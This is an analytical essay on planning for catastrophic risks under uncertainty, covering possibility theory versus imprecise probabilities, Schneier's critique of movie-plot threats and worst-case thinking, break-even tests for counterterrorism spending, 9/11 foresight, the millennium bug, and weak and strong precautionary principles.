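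That is still an enormous loss, but it has little to do with the residual, because the government's modellers were already studying a fast-spreading epidemic. An analyst who ranked options by expected harm and accounted for the uncertainty in the estimated rate of spread could also have favoured acting early, since waiting would be disastrous if the true rate was high.

A strict quarantine also had a striking worst case, such as a 10% or 20% fall in national output. Shackle never explained how to compare deaths with lost output. Derbyshire suggests that decision-makers rank their objectives and consider them in order. Two ministers could therefore agree on how surprising every outcome would be and still make opposite decisions, if one ranked preventing deaths first and the other the economy.

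### Betz's three classes of outcome

Analysts often disagree about whether an outcome is possible at all, and a grade such as 0.4 can hide that disagreement. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) sorts outcomes by what analysts have shown about them. Analysts verify a possibility by showing that it is consistent with what they know, and falsify it by showing that it conflicts with what they know. Verifying a possibility does not mean showing that it will happen. The remaining outcomes are those that people have described but nobody has shown to be possible or impossible.

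Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, proposed finer distinctions among possibilities to avoid a dilemma. If planners count only verified possibilities, they leave out dangers that nobody has studied enough to verify, but if they count everything that nobody has refuted, they have to take many wild ideas seriously.

Sea-level rise is an example of the first mistake. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, criticizes the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The IPCC took its range of possible sea-level rise entirely from climate models, even though scientists knew the models left out an important mechanism in the melting of the polar ice sheets. The top of the range was only the worst outcome anyone had verified as possible. The IPCC has since added upper bounds that do not come from those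 models.

With Betz's classes, a planner can report two worst cases: the most harmful outcome that analysts have verified as possible and the most harmful one that they haven't ruled out. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) notes that standard decision rules may not fit this scheme. For instance, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option can favor different options depending on which kind of worst case it uses.

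It is hard to show that an outcome is impossible. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating, some people worried that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. The safety group replied that no consistent physical theory allowed such black holes to be both stable and able to grow. Betz considers the collider presumably safe, but points out that refuting every known theory of a disaster does not refute theories nobody has thought of. A limit on the outcome itself is more secure. For example, the amount of water in the ice sheets limits how far their melting can raise the sea, regardless of how they melt.

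Katzav thinks that "nobody has ruled it out" is too weak a reason to take an outcome seriously. For example, a six-year-old cannot rule out that the six-year-old next door is hacking into an offline computer game at night while the computer is off, because neither child knows enough about hacking. Katzav would call an outcome possible only if it is consistent with at least a roughly correct account of how the relevant part of the world works. Hopster notes that writers on precaution agree that a threat has to be a realistic possibility and not "a far-fetched fantasy." Katzav's requirement keeps the list of possibilities manageable, but it would leave out dangers in fields where nobody yet has a roughly correct account.

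### What a grade of 0.4 means

The same possibility value means different things on different authors' scales. On Shackle's scale, a possibility of 0.4 is a surprise of 6 out of 10. The climate scientist Judith Curry grades possibilities by how good the evidence is. On her scale, outcomes that have happened before under comparable conditions get at least 0.8, and an outcome at 0.4 depends on a model simulation and on how plausible its inputs are. If experts seriously disagree about whether an outcome is possible, it gets less than 0.1. A planner worried about worst cases might give such an outcome more attention because of that disagreement.

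Katzav holds that planners either should not act on an outcome graded below 1 or may not need to. On this reading, the engineer at the power station could reasonably ignore a regional failure graded 0.7. In Shackle's method, the same grade corresponds to a surprise of only 3, and a regional failure could easily be the loss that determines the engineer's decision.

Two analysts who agreed on what the grades mean could still disagree on the number. Kaplan and Garrick could ask someone to compare their confidence with drawing from a basket of 1,000 coupons, but Shackle's scale has no such reference point. Its grades are also hard to check afterwards. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Giving many events a possibility of 0.4 doesn't imply any such frequency, so an analyst could use bad grades for years without anyone being able to show that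 they were bad.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In an experiment reported in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people for extreme values for outcomes such as deaths in further waves of coronavirus. They asked some for values that were extreme "yet still probable", others for values that were extreme "yet still plausible", and others for surprising values. "Probable" and "plausible" produced similar answers, while "surprising" produced more extreme ones. Asking for surprising values is therefore useful for planners who want a wider range of scenarios. But the more extreme answers were not necessarily more accurate, and the experiment did not test whether two people would give the same scenario the same grade.

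Experts disagree about probabilities too. Curry describes a survey in which 90 experts estimated the sea-level rise that had an 83% chance of not being exceeded if the planet warmed by 4.5°C. The overall result was around 1 metre, but six experts gave more than 2.5 metres and one gave more than 6. These experts would still disagree about ice sheets if the survey had not asked for probabilities.

Grading possibility is most tempting when probability estimates are weakest. Whalen, Taylor and colleagues (2010) proposed a measure of possibility for events whose probability is hard to distinguish from zero, such as a release of hazardous material from a high-containment laboratory. Only a few such accidents have happened, and people added safeguards after each one, so the past accident rate may no longer apply.

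A planner still has to decide how much to spend. Suppose that preventing a regional failure after the next fault would cost €10 million and avoid €1 billion in damage. The money is well spent if the probability of a regional failure is above 1%. A planner who knows only that its possibility is 0.7 cannot tell whether the probability is that high. Multiplying 0.7 by €1 billion would not give the expected harm either, because grades of possibility need not add up to 1 as probabilities do, and in the engineer's list they add up to 2.1.

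### The Bayesian reply

Some statisticians see no need for a separate measure of possibility. Betz quotes O'Hagan and Oakley, who wrote that probability is "uniquely appropriate" for all forms of uncertainty. A Bayesian who finds a single number too exact can use imprecise probabilities, which give each outcome a range. The two approaches fit together mathematically, and *Possibility theory and its applications* presents numerical possibility theory as a simple way to reason with imprecise probabilities. Necessity becomes the lowest probability an outcome could have, and possibility becomes the highest:

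N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A)

The engineer's grades then mean that a contained failure has a probability between 0.3 and 1, a regional failure between 0 and 0.7, and the residual between 0 and 0.4. When the colleague suggests the new scenario, the engineer gives it the same range as the residual, 0 to 0.4, and the other ranges do not change. So an analyst can avoid the residual problem without giving up probability, as long as the ranges are wide enough.

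Katzav objects that this brings back the numbers that possibility theory was supposed to avoid. He discusses a study by Le Cozannet and colleagues, who started from the IPCC's judgment that, with high emissions, there was at least a 66% chance that the sea would rise by between 0.52 and 0.98 metres by 2100. They gave that range a possibility of 1 and everything outside it 0.34 or less. Planners should clearly act on a danger with a probability of up to 34%, so Katzav thinks it makes no sense to class it as less than fully possible. This is a good objection to using upper probabilities with Katzav's meaning of the grades, but it doesn't apply to someone who uses only the ranges.

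His deeper worry is that the original probabilities are unreliable. Around 2010, leading climate models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's main circulation this century only if modellers added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that had caused past collapses. Models that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong, so counting how many agree gives a misleading probability. Corey Dethier, another philosopher, answers that a simplified model can still be reliable and may be the best one available. The IPCC has dealt with the problem partly by widening its ranges. In 2013 it treated an interval that covered 90% of the model results as having only about a 66% chance of containing the true value.

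Katzav also wants to distinguish rare events from events that may not be possible at all. Supervolcanoes do erupt, though rarely, while scientists have not established whether collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs could raise the sea substantially by 2100. Imprecise probabilities can express the difference with a narrow range near zero for the eruption and a wide range for the ice cliffs. Katzav replies that nobody knows enough to set a useful upper limit for the ice cliffs. That is fair, but an analyst who cannot defend 0.3 as an upper limit on a probability will also struggle to defend 0.3 as a grade of possibility. Betz's classes avoid this problem because they need no numbers.

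Imprecise probabilities are also more useful when a planner is deciding whether to spend money. In possibility theory, an outcome can have a necessity above 0 only if its possibility is 1, so a regional failure with a possibility of 0.7 has a lower limit of 0. But records from other power stations might convince the engineer that at least 2% of serious faults spread across a region. Imprecise probabilities can include that minimum, giving a range of 2% to 70%. This range is entirely above the 1% needed to justify spending the €10 million, while a range of 0 to 70% leaves the decision open.

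## The security argument against planning for specific plots

Schneier thinks it is a mistake to plan around particular attacks, because terrorists can see which targets a government has guarded and attack something else. A power station, by contrast, does not fail in a new way because an engineer has prepared for the old one. Schneier also argues more broadly against worst-case thinking, and that argument would apply to floods and reactors as much as to bombs. The two arguments have different weak points, so a planner can accept one without the other.

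### Defences that depend on a good guess

Schneier coined the term "movie-plot threat" in 2005, and *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"* defines it as a scenario that causes undue fear solely because it is so specific. One of his examples is terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. Another comes from New York, where residents opposed a lift at a subway station because someone might ride up in it with a bomb. Critics say some AI disaster scenarios cause undue fear for the same reason.

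Schneier (2005) argues in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* that a defence against one plot helps only if the attackers choose that plot. A government that spends billions on protecting subways has wasted the money if terrorists bomb a bus instead. *Schneier on Security Theater* (2006) applies this to airports that buy machines for analysing liquids and then face solid explosives.

Schneier would rather spend money on intelligence, on investigators who find terrorists and cut off their funds, and on emergency response, because these help whatever the attackers are planning. This is close to Clarke's advice to prepare schools and workplaces in ways that are useful in many disasters, although Clarke reaches it by imagining more catastrophes, not fewer as Schneier does.

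Officials have reasons to guard particular targets anyway. Voters notice visible measures, even useless ones. If terrorists attack a chemical plant, the public will demand to know why nobody protected chemical plants, and it will not accept not knowing the target as an excuse. Schneier also mentions the managers who turned off mobile phone service in some tunnels, and who will still have done their jobs if a bomb goes off in a different tunnel.

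### When attackers switch targets

An attacker who sees that one target is guarded can pick another, which is called substitution. Suppose terrorists want to kill as many people as possible. An attack on a railway station would kill 100 people if it succeeded, and it has an 80% chance of success, so the expected number of deaths is 80. An attack on a bus depot, their next-best target, would kill 70 with the same chance of success, so the expected number is 56. Guards at the station would cut the chance of success there to 20%, and the expected deaths to 20.

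If the terrorists still attacked the station, the guards would prevent 60 expected deaths. But the terrorists will attack the depot instead, so the guards prevent only 80 − 56 = 24. If the depot were as good a target as the station, the guards would prevent none. The value of guarding the best target therefore depends on how much worse the next one is for the attacker.

Schneier, in *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian*, makes three exaggerated claims that would reduce this value to zero: that the number of targets is infinite, that the odds of an attack on any one of them are zero, and that a terrorist loses nothing by switching targets. He admits elsewhere that some targets are more attractive than others, such as aeroplanes, where a small bomb can kill everyone on board. A terrorist can also lose a lot by switching. The plotters of 11 September 2001 needed people who could fly large jets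 and were willing to die, and a group that has spent years finding and training such people cannot easily use them to attack a shopping centre with the same effect.

Substitution also requires an opponent who can choose another target. A levee in New Orleans does not divert the next hurricane to another city. Schneier used Hurricane Katrina as another example of how hard it is to guess correctly, but forecasters had predicted it correctly. His first argument is much weaker against planning for particular storms or industrial accidents than against planning for particular attacks.

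### Why a detailed plot seems likely

Adding a detail to a plot can never make it more likely. For any two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A happens in every case where both happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The two psychologists described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Participants then judged how likely various statements about her were. They tended to think it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

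Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To rule this out, the psychologists ran a version in which no participant saw both statements. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins reports the result for 86 people who ranked statements from most to least likely. "Bank teller and feminist" got an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" got 4.4, so people still judged the more detailed statement more likely.

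The same thing happens with forecasts. *Conjunction Fallacy* discusses an experiment in which one group judged the chance that two countries would suspend diplomatic relations, and another judged the chance of an invasion followed by a suspension. The second story seemed more plausible, although it has to be less likely. The invasion gives people a reason for the suspension, and a named target and a clever method make a terrorist plot convincing in the same way. People make this error much less often when asked how many cases out of a hundred fit each description.

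A planner can also get the probability right and then ignore it. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people pay attention to how bad it would be and hardly notice how unlikely it is. His evidence includes experiments about electric shocks and arsenic in drinking water. In experiments of this kind, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless shock as to accept a certain one. When researchers vividly described the cancer that arsenic causes, people would pay no more to remove a risk that was ten times as large.

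Officials can build this mistake into their procedures. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) describes a scale that the US Department of Homeland Security often used to decide which targets to protect. The scale added up to 80 points for a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and 0 for likelihood would therefore rank above one with 50 and 20, by 80 points to 70. If the department had multiplied the two scores, as in a calculation of expected harm, the first target would have scored zero.

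### Long plots and large classes of plots

Suppose an attack needs seven steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that the whole plot works is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

The number of steps in a plot affects its chance of success less than how hard the steps are. A seven-step plot with a 50% chance of success at each step has a 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008 chance of succeeding overall, or less than 1%. With an 80% chance at each step, the overall chance is 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, or 21%, which is high for a terrorist attack. Attackers who can start again after a failure would then have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

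A class of threats can also be likely when every plot in it is unlikely. As with the thousand kinds of disaster in the argument about Clarke, a thousand independent plots with a 1 in 1,000 chance each give a 63% chance of at least one this year. A planner could respond to them in different ways:

| Defence | Chance of at least one attack this year |
|---|---|
| None | 63.2% |
| Perfect protection against 10 of the plots | 62.9% |
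| A measure that halves the chance of every plot | 39.4% |

Perfect protection against ten plots barely changes the total risk, even if no attacker switches to another plot. This is the strongest argument for Schneier's preference for intelligence and emergency response.

The 63% figure depends on the plots being independent, but real plots often are not. If the same few people are behind hundreds of them, one arrest could stop them all. That would make investigators an even better investment compared with guards.

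### Novelists and the Department of Homeland Security

In the mid-2000s the DHS hired science-fiction writers for a day to think of ways terrorists could attack the United States. It later worked with SIGMA, a group of science-fiction writers. In WNYC Studios' *Science Fiction in the National Interest*, Chris Christopher, the official who first called for the collaboration, says that people who keep thinking the same way will keep getting the same results.

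Schneier (2009), in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security*, recalls calling the exercise "embarrassing" at the time. He says that people who list threats start with the serious ones and reach the outlandish ones only when pushed for more. The outlandish ones are then the freshest in their minds, and people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of it. Good writers also make their plots vivid. If the writers come up with 137 threats, people will think there are more threats in total, even if they can see that 137 is absurd.

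Schneier's evidence for this is indirect. He draws on four experiments in which Magne Jørgensen found the opposite effect, that doing more risk analysis could make software engineers more optimistic about their projects. Schneier explains the difference by saying that engineers feel in control of a project and tend to finish their lists with minor risks, while people who imagine terrorism feel less in control and finish with the most frightening ones. He may be right, but he cites no experiment in which security planners invented attacks and then gave estimates.

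He does say that brainstorming scenarios can lead to new insights, and he approved when science-fiction writers at a 2009 homeland security conference helped other attendees think differently. When the French army announced its own team of writers in 2019, he asked only that people who know the science and technology stay in charge.

### What people had imagined before 9/11

The case for hiring novelists assumes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a failure of imagination. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, used that phrase, and its executive summary, reproduced by OnTheIssues, calls this the most important failure. Schneier disagrees. He blames some lucky breaks the attackers had, as well as the FBI, which he says failed at both central coordination and local control.

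Much of the evidence in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* supports him. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways Osama bin Laden might use an aircraft. They thought it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Planners at NORAD, the North American air defence command, considered adding a hijacked airliner crashing into the Pentagon to an exercise about a war in Korea, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject. The commissioners wrote that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined".

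The 9/11 Commission also meant something broader by imagination. Its main complaint was that leaders did not grasp how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Inventing more plots would not necessarily have fixed that, and Schneier's criticism of novelists does not address this complaint.

The commissioners' more practical complaint is harder for Schneier to dismiss. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never worked through how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The commissioners believe that if it had, it would soon have noticed that the plotters needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, and it could have treated flight training as a warning sign. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona. In August, officials arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota.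 The news had no effect on warnings, and the acting director of the FBI did not hear about the arrest until 11 September.

This was partly the coordination failure Schneier describes. But the investigators he wants to fund still have to decide what to look for, and working through a specific plot is one way to do that. It would have taken a few analysts' time.

Hindsight makes it easy to identify the right plot, though. Richard Clarke, who advised the White House on counterterrorism (not the sociologist Lee Clarke), testified that there were tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands, and that a suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory. A scenario was worth the analysts' attention if it implied a sign they could check with little effort, as the suicide hijacking scenario did.

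### Four objections to worst-case thinking

In his 2010 essay, Schneier turned from specific plots to worst-case thinking in general, by which he means treating the worst outcome as if it were certain. He raises four objections, some stronger than others.

He complains that worst-case thinkers ignore half of the costs and benefits. For example, a planner who looks only at the worst thing that could happen on a plane will miss the road deaths that airport security can cause. Delays at airports lead some people to drive instead of fly, and Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year in the United States. They put the number of people killed by Muslim extremists outside war zones at 200 to 300 a year worldwide in the years after 9/11.

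This objection is strong against anyone who treats a small chance as a certainty. *Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) gives the example of Vice President Dick Cheney, who reportedly wanted to respond that way to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the estimate of expected harm by 100. The objection is weak against someone who uses the worst case to decide what to study and then counts the costs of each response.

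Schneier also accuses worst-case thinkers of begging the question, since they assume that anyone who proposes something must prove that the worst case is impossible. Hardly anyone can prove that, as physicists found when people asked about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. But Schneier also says that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo, which puts a burden of proof on a company that wants to build a new kind of reactor, too. The important question is how much proof to require. An engineer can try to show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million a year, but not that it is zero.

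Another of his objections is that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear plant could melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Planes that fly through volcanic ash may crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs may not reach transplant patients in time. Carlo Graziani, who commented on the essay, thought this was the same as the objection about costs. He was mostly right, because people can argue for either side only by looking at one side's worst case at a time.

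Comparing the worst cases on both sides would give a single answer, but it could easily be a silly one. Anarchy is worse than a meltdown, so the rule would favour building the plant, even though a power shortage is very unlikely to end in anarchy. To avoid this, the planner has to consider how likely each outcome is.

Schneier's last objection is that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" by focusing on what people do not know and can only imagine. He is right that being able to imagine a disaster is no evidence that it is likely, but this is his weakest objection in the cases that worry Clarke, where little is known. Another reader replied that nobody has a probability distribution for fairly unique events, and that making one up is worse than admitting ignorance. A third reader pointed out that the oil industry had dismissed as unthinkable a disaster like the Gulf of Mexico spill, which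 was under way when Schneier posted the essay in May 2010.

### The break-even test

Schneier wants planners to weigh costs against benefits, which seems to require a probability. Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, turn the problem around and ask how likely an attack would have to be for a defence to be worth its cost. If an attack has a yearly probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a measure reduces that risk by a fraction *r*, then the measure saves *p* × *L* × *r* a year on average. If it costs *C* a year, it pays when

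p > C / (rL)

Clarke's evacuation problem was a special case in which *r* was 1, because leaving the city avoided all of the avoidable harm. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and would halve the risk of an attack that would cause $10 billion in losses. The threshold is 10 million / (0.5 × 10 billion) = 0.002, or 0.2% a year. The planner only has to decide whether such an attack would happen more often than once in 500 years without the measure. Experts who put the annual probability at 1% and at 10% would both agree to pay for it.

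Mueller and Stewart applied the test to the increase in US spending on domestic homeland security after 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed the extra money had reduced the risk by 45 percentage points, a figure they considered generous. For the spending to break even, the country would have had to face 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded and cost $100 million each, or more than four a day. For attacks on the scale of the 2005 London bombings, at $5 billion each, the number was 33 a year. An attack as costly as 9/11, at $200 billion, would have had to happen about once a year, and a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York, at $5 trillion, once every 30 years. They concluded that the government had misspent a great deal of the money.

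Judging counterterrorism spending as a whole can obscure individual measures that are worth the money. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) say that hardened cockpit doors appear to be cost-effective. Assuming the FBI reduces the risk by 90%, they also calculate that its counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion would break even if an attack like 9/11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. This supports spending on investigation, as Schneier would expect, though 90% is another generous assumption.

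The cockpit doors complicate his argument because they defend against one kind of plot. The 9/11 Commission lists them among the changes that officials might have made if they had seriously examined a suicide hijacking. Hijackers who cannot reach the controls can still attack something else, but few alternatives would let a small group with knives do as much damage as an airliner. A specific defence can be worth the money when it is cheap and the attackers' next-best plot would do much less damage.

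Planners also have to guess *r*, and substitution makes it easy to guess too high. In the $10 million example, a measure might halve the risk at the target it protects but reduce the total risk by only 5%, because most attackers switch to other targets. The threshold then rises from 0.2% to 2%.

### When the past is a poor guide

Applying the test also means judging whether the real probability is above the threshold, which Mueller and Stewart do mostly from the record of past attacks. Critics can reply that this record may mislead because terrorists learn and adapt. Before 9/11, al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke complained to the national security adviser that one school of thought treated the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, al Qaeda would have needed more than 200 years to kill as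 many people as the nearly 3,000 who died on 9/11.

Several months earlier, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had warned against redefining counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, because most of the terrorism the country was likely to face would not be of that kind. He was right about most attacks, but the expected harm depended on the rare catastrophic one.

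Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone who predicts a sudden jump in destruction should explain why it will happen. They cite data in which deaths from terrorism declined after 1998, and note that 9/11 turned out to be an aberration, though people treated it as the first of many such attacks. In 1996 the terrorism scholar Walter Laqueur wrote that some groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. By Mueller and Stewart's account, none had done so by 2011.

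Which side is right depends on the size of the attack. Bombings like London's would have to be enormously more frequent than they have been for the extra $75 billion to break even. For a nuclear explosion, the spending breaks even at one attack every 30 years, and the lack of any such attack so far does not show how likely one is. A planner who puts the chance at 5% a year would find the spending worth the money, if it really reduces that risk by 45 percentage points. Mueller and Stewart reply that someone with that fear should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on protecting buildings across the country. This is sensible, but it also means planning for one particular catastrophe.

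### Using a plot as a test

Schneier argues against building defences for one plot, but a planner can also use a plot to test a defence that has to work against many. In 1998 Richard Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base. But the president would have to decide when the pilots could fire, and the officials had no procedure for getting that decision from him.

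This would have been a problem with any hostile aircraft, so the exercise was useful even if no terrorist would ever steal a Learjet. However, it ended without a clear solution.

Schneier has accepted something like this use of scenarios. In 2016 a false alarm about a gunman caused chaos at Kennedy Airport in New York. He called it a movie-plot threat and said that defending against it specifically made no sense, but that police need training in this type of scenario in general, because panic can kill more people than terrorists do. Another reader of his 2010 essay, Clive Robinson, suggested that a city already buying equipment for a likely emergency could broaden the training slightly to cover rarer emergencies of the same kind almost for free.

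A frightening plot can also prompt people to act when they otherwise wouldn't. Sunstein points out in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that the habits of mind that cause overreaction can also correct neglect, since people are more likely to protect themselves when they picture what could go wrong. But a test designed to alarm people may leave them more worried about the plot than about the fault it exposed. If officials had responded to the 1998 exercise by asking for better security around Learjets, they would still have had no way to get the president's orders to a fighter pilot in time.

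## When the possibility of a catastrophe justifies acting

Including a disaster in a plan is a small burden compared with evacuating a city or invading a country, so a planner who accepts Clarke's case for considering the worst still has to decide which possibilities are serious enough to act on. Furedi (2009), in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that possibilistic thinkers have no good way to decide this, because they ask what can possibly go wrong, and that question always invites the answer "everything".

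Clarke asked for a balance between the two kinds of thinking, but Furedi doubts it would last. He says that politicians who have both a risk assessment and a frightening scenario tend to act on the scenario. He blames a wider loss of confidence in science and knowledge. His evidence is mostly quotations from politicians, sociologists and campaigners, which show that many people talk this way but not how often such talk changes what governments do.

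### Ignorance as a reason to act

More specifically, Furedi accuses possibilistic thinkers of counting ignorance as evidence of danger. In February 2002 a reporter asked the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi found almost the same words in a Greenpeace discussion paper about protecting the environment.

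Whether the saying is true depends on how hard anyone has looked. Let *p* be the probability that the weapons exist before a search, and *d* the chance that the search would find them if they did. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a danger has a 50% probability before a search, and the search has an 80% chance of finding it if it exists, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 17%. With only a 10% chance of finding it, the probability falls to about 47%. Rumsfeld's and Greenpeace's sayings are therefore fair warnings about poor searches. But finding nothing cannot make the danger more likely, as long as the search is more likely to turn something up when the danger exists.

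President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Arnoldussen (2009), in *Precautionary Logic and a Policy of Moderation*, counts this kind of rhetoric as precautionary, along with a 2004 article by Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who argued that countries have a duty to prevent security disasters, even if that means violating another country's sovereignty.

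Precautionary reasoning supported the invasion of Iraq, although people usually associate precaution with holding back. Furedi quotes the British prime minister, Tony Blair, saying in March 2004, "This is not a time to err on the side of caution." Jessica Stern, whom Furedi also cites, calls this tendency "action bias" and thinks the precautionary approach to Iraq made the world more dangerous.

Inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons after the invasion. That alone doesn't prove the decision was unreasonable, since a sensible decision based on the available evidence can still turn out to be wrong. Bush's argument had a worse fault, which was visible beforehand. It would have supported an invasion however little the inspectors found, and it considered the worst that could follow from waiting but not from a war.

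### The one percent doctrine

Vice President Cheney wanted to respond to a 1% chance of a nuclear-armed al Qaeda as if it were a certainty. This became known as the "one percent doctrine", after the journalist Ron Suskind's book of that name. Wardman and Mythen (2016), in *Risk Communication*, cite it as an example of "pre-emptive delirium", in which officials act on remote dangers as if they were likely.

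Cheney's doctrine names a probability, so it is a threshold rule and not purely possibilistic. The Army Corps of Engineers seems to have used a threshold rule in New Orleans too, but it made the opposite mistake by treating a small chance as zero, while Cheney wanted to treat a small chance as 100%.

Suppose a government receives 100 unrelated warnings of nuclear plots, each with a 1% chance of being true. Investigating them all at $1 million each would cost $100 million and uncover one real plot on average, which is well worth the money. If the government instead invaded a country in response to each warning, it would fight about 99 mistaken wars. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack is a very good reason to investigate, which Cheney's critics sometimes overlook, but it doesn't justify everything that certainty would.

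### The millennium bug

Furedi's other main case is the millennium bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. Furedi collects predictions of what would follow. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, expected 30% of companies worldwide to have a critical software failure. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni warned of a possible famine in the United States, and a Pentagon consultant said he could not rule out a social collapse like Rwanda's. Lloyd's of London announced that it would not insure ships without a certificate that they were ready for the date change.

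Furedi writes that governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem. The US Department of Commerce estimated the American share at about $100 billion.

Very little of what people feared happened. Some monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone, and the United States lost data from some of its spy satellites for several hours. One of the more serious failures was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated mothers' ages. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results, and nobody noticed for months.

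Programmers who had spent years on repairs said the quiet night showed they had succeeded, while sceptics said it showed there had never been much to fear. Both groups would have expected a quiet night in a country that had repaired its computers, so the quiet there is almost no evidence for either view. Countries that did few repairs provide better evidence.

Italy and Russia started their Y2K repairs late and spent far less on them than the United States or Britain, yet neither had serious disruption. This is strong evidence against the most extreme predictions, which held that there would be famine or financial collapse even if the world's computer systems were partly repaired. It also suggests that much of the spending achieved little.

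The comparison can't show that nobody needed to make repairs, because it doesn't include a case in which every country did nothing. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did. Countries that started late could also install software that American companies had already corrected, and learn from earlier work which machines didn't need attention. Spending figures are also hard to compare, because some organisations counted new computers they would have bought anyway. Many small American businesses did little and had no serious trouble, but they too used corrected software and relied on banks that had made repairs.

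Furedi thinks precaution mainly turned a technical problem, the Y2K bug, into an apocalyptic threat. He quotes a commentator who blamed the scare on consultants' fees but also said that many people with no money at stake sincerely believed in the danger. The weak part of Furedi's argument is that he doesn't separate the scare from the repairs. Engineers knew the bug's cause and the exact date it would take effect, and they could set a test computer's clock forward to see what broke, even though people described the bug as an "unknown unknown".

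That let planners choose what to repair. If the bug printed the wrong date on a library's overdue notices, the librarian could fix it in January. An air traffic control system needed testing beforehand, because a failure could kill people before anyone fixed it. The Sheffield laboratory's system also needed testing beforehand, because its failure was hard to notice. A planner who asked how harmful, visible and reversible each failure would be could have spent much less than one who tried to check everything.

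### Weak and strong precaution

Governments had already written rules for acting on incomplete evidence, mostly to protect health and the environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment. It calls for precautions and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the potentially harmful activity.

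The Rio Declaration states a weak version of the precautionary principle, and the Wingspread Statement a stronger one. Some versions go further still, such as a declaration from a conference on Europe's seas that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient reason to stop it.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) does not object to the weak versions of the principle. He says that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although the expected number of deaths is only one. He also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence regulation.

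This is sensible, but a weak principle leaves much of the decision open. The Rio Declaration rules out one bad excuse for delay but doesn't specify how much to spend. Someone still has to judge whether a measure is cost-effective, which is hard to do without any idea of how likely the harm is.

Sunstein thinks a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Such a principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, but regulation creates risks too. If a government keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe, some patients may die for lack of it. If the government approves the drug early, others may die from side effects. A rule against creating any risk forbids both choices, along with every compromise between them.

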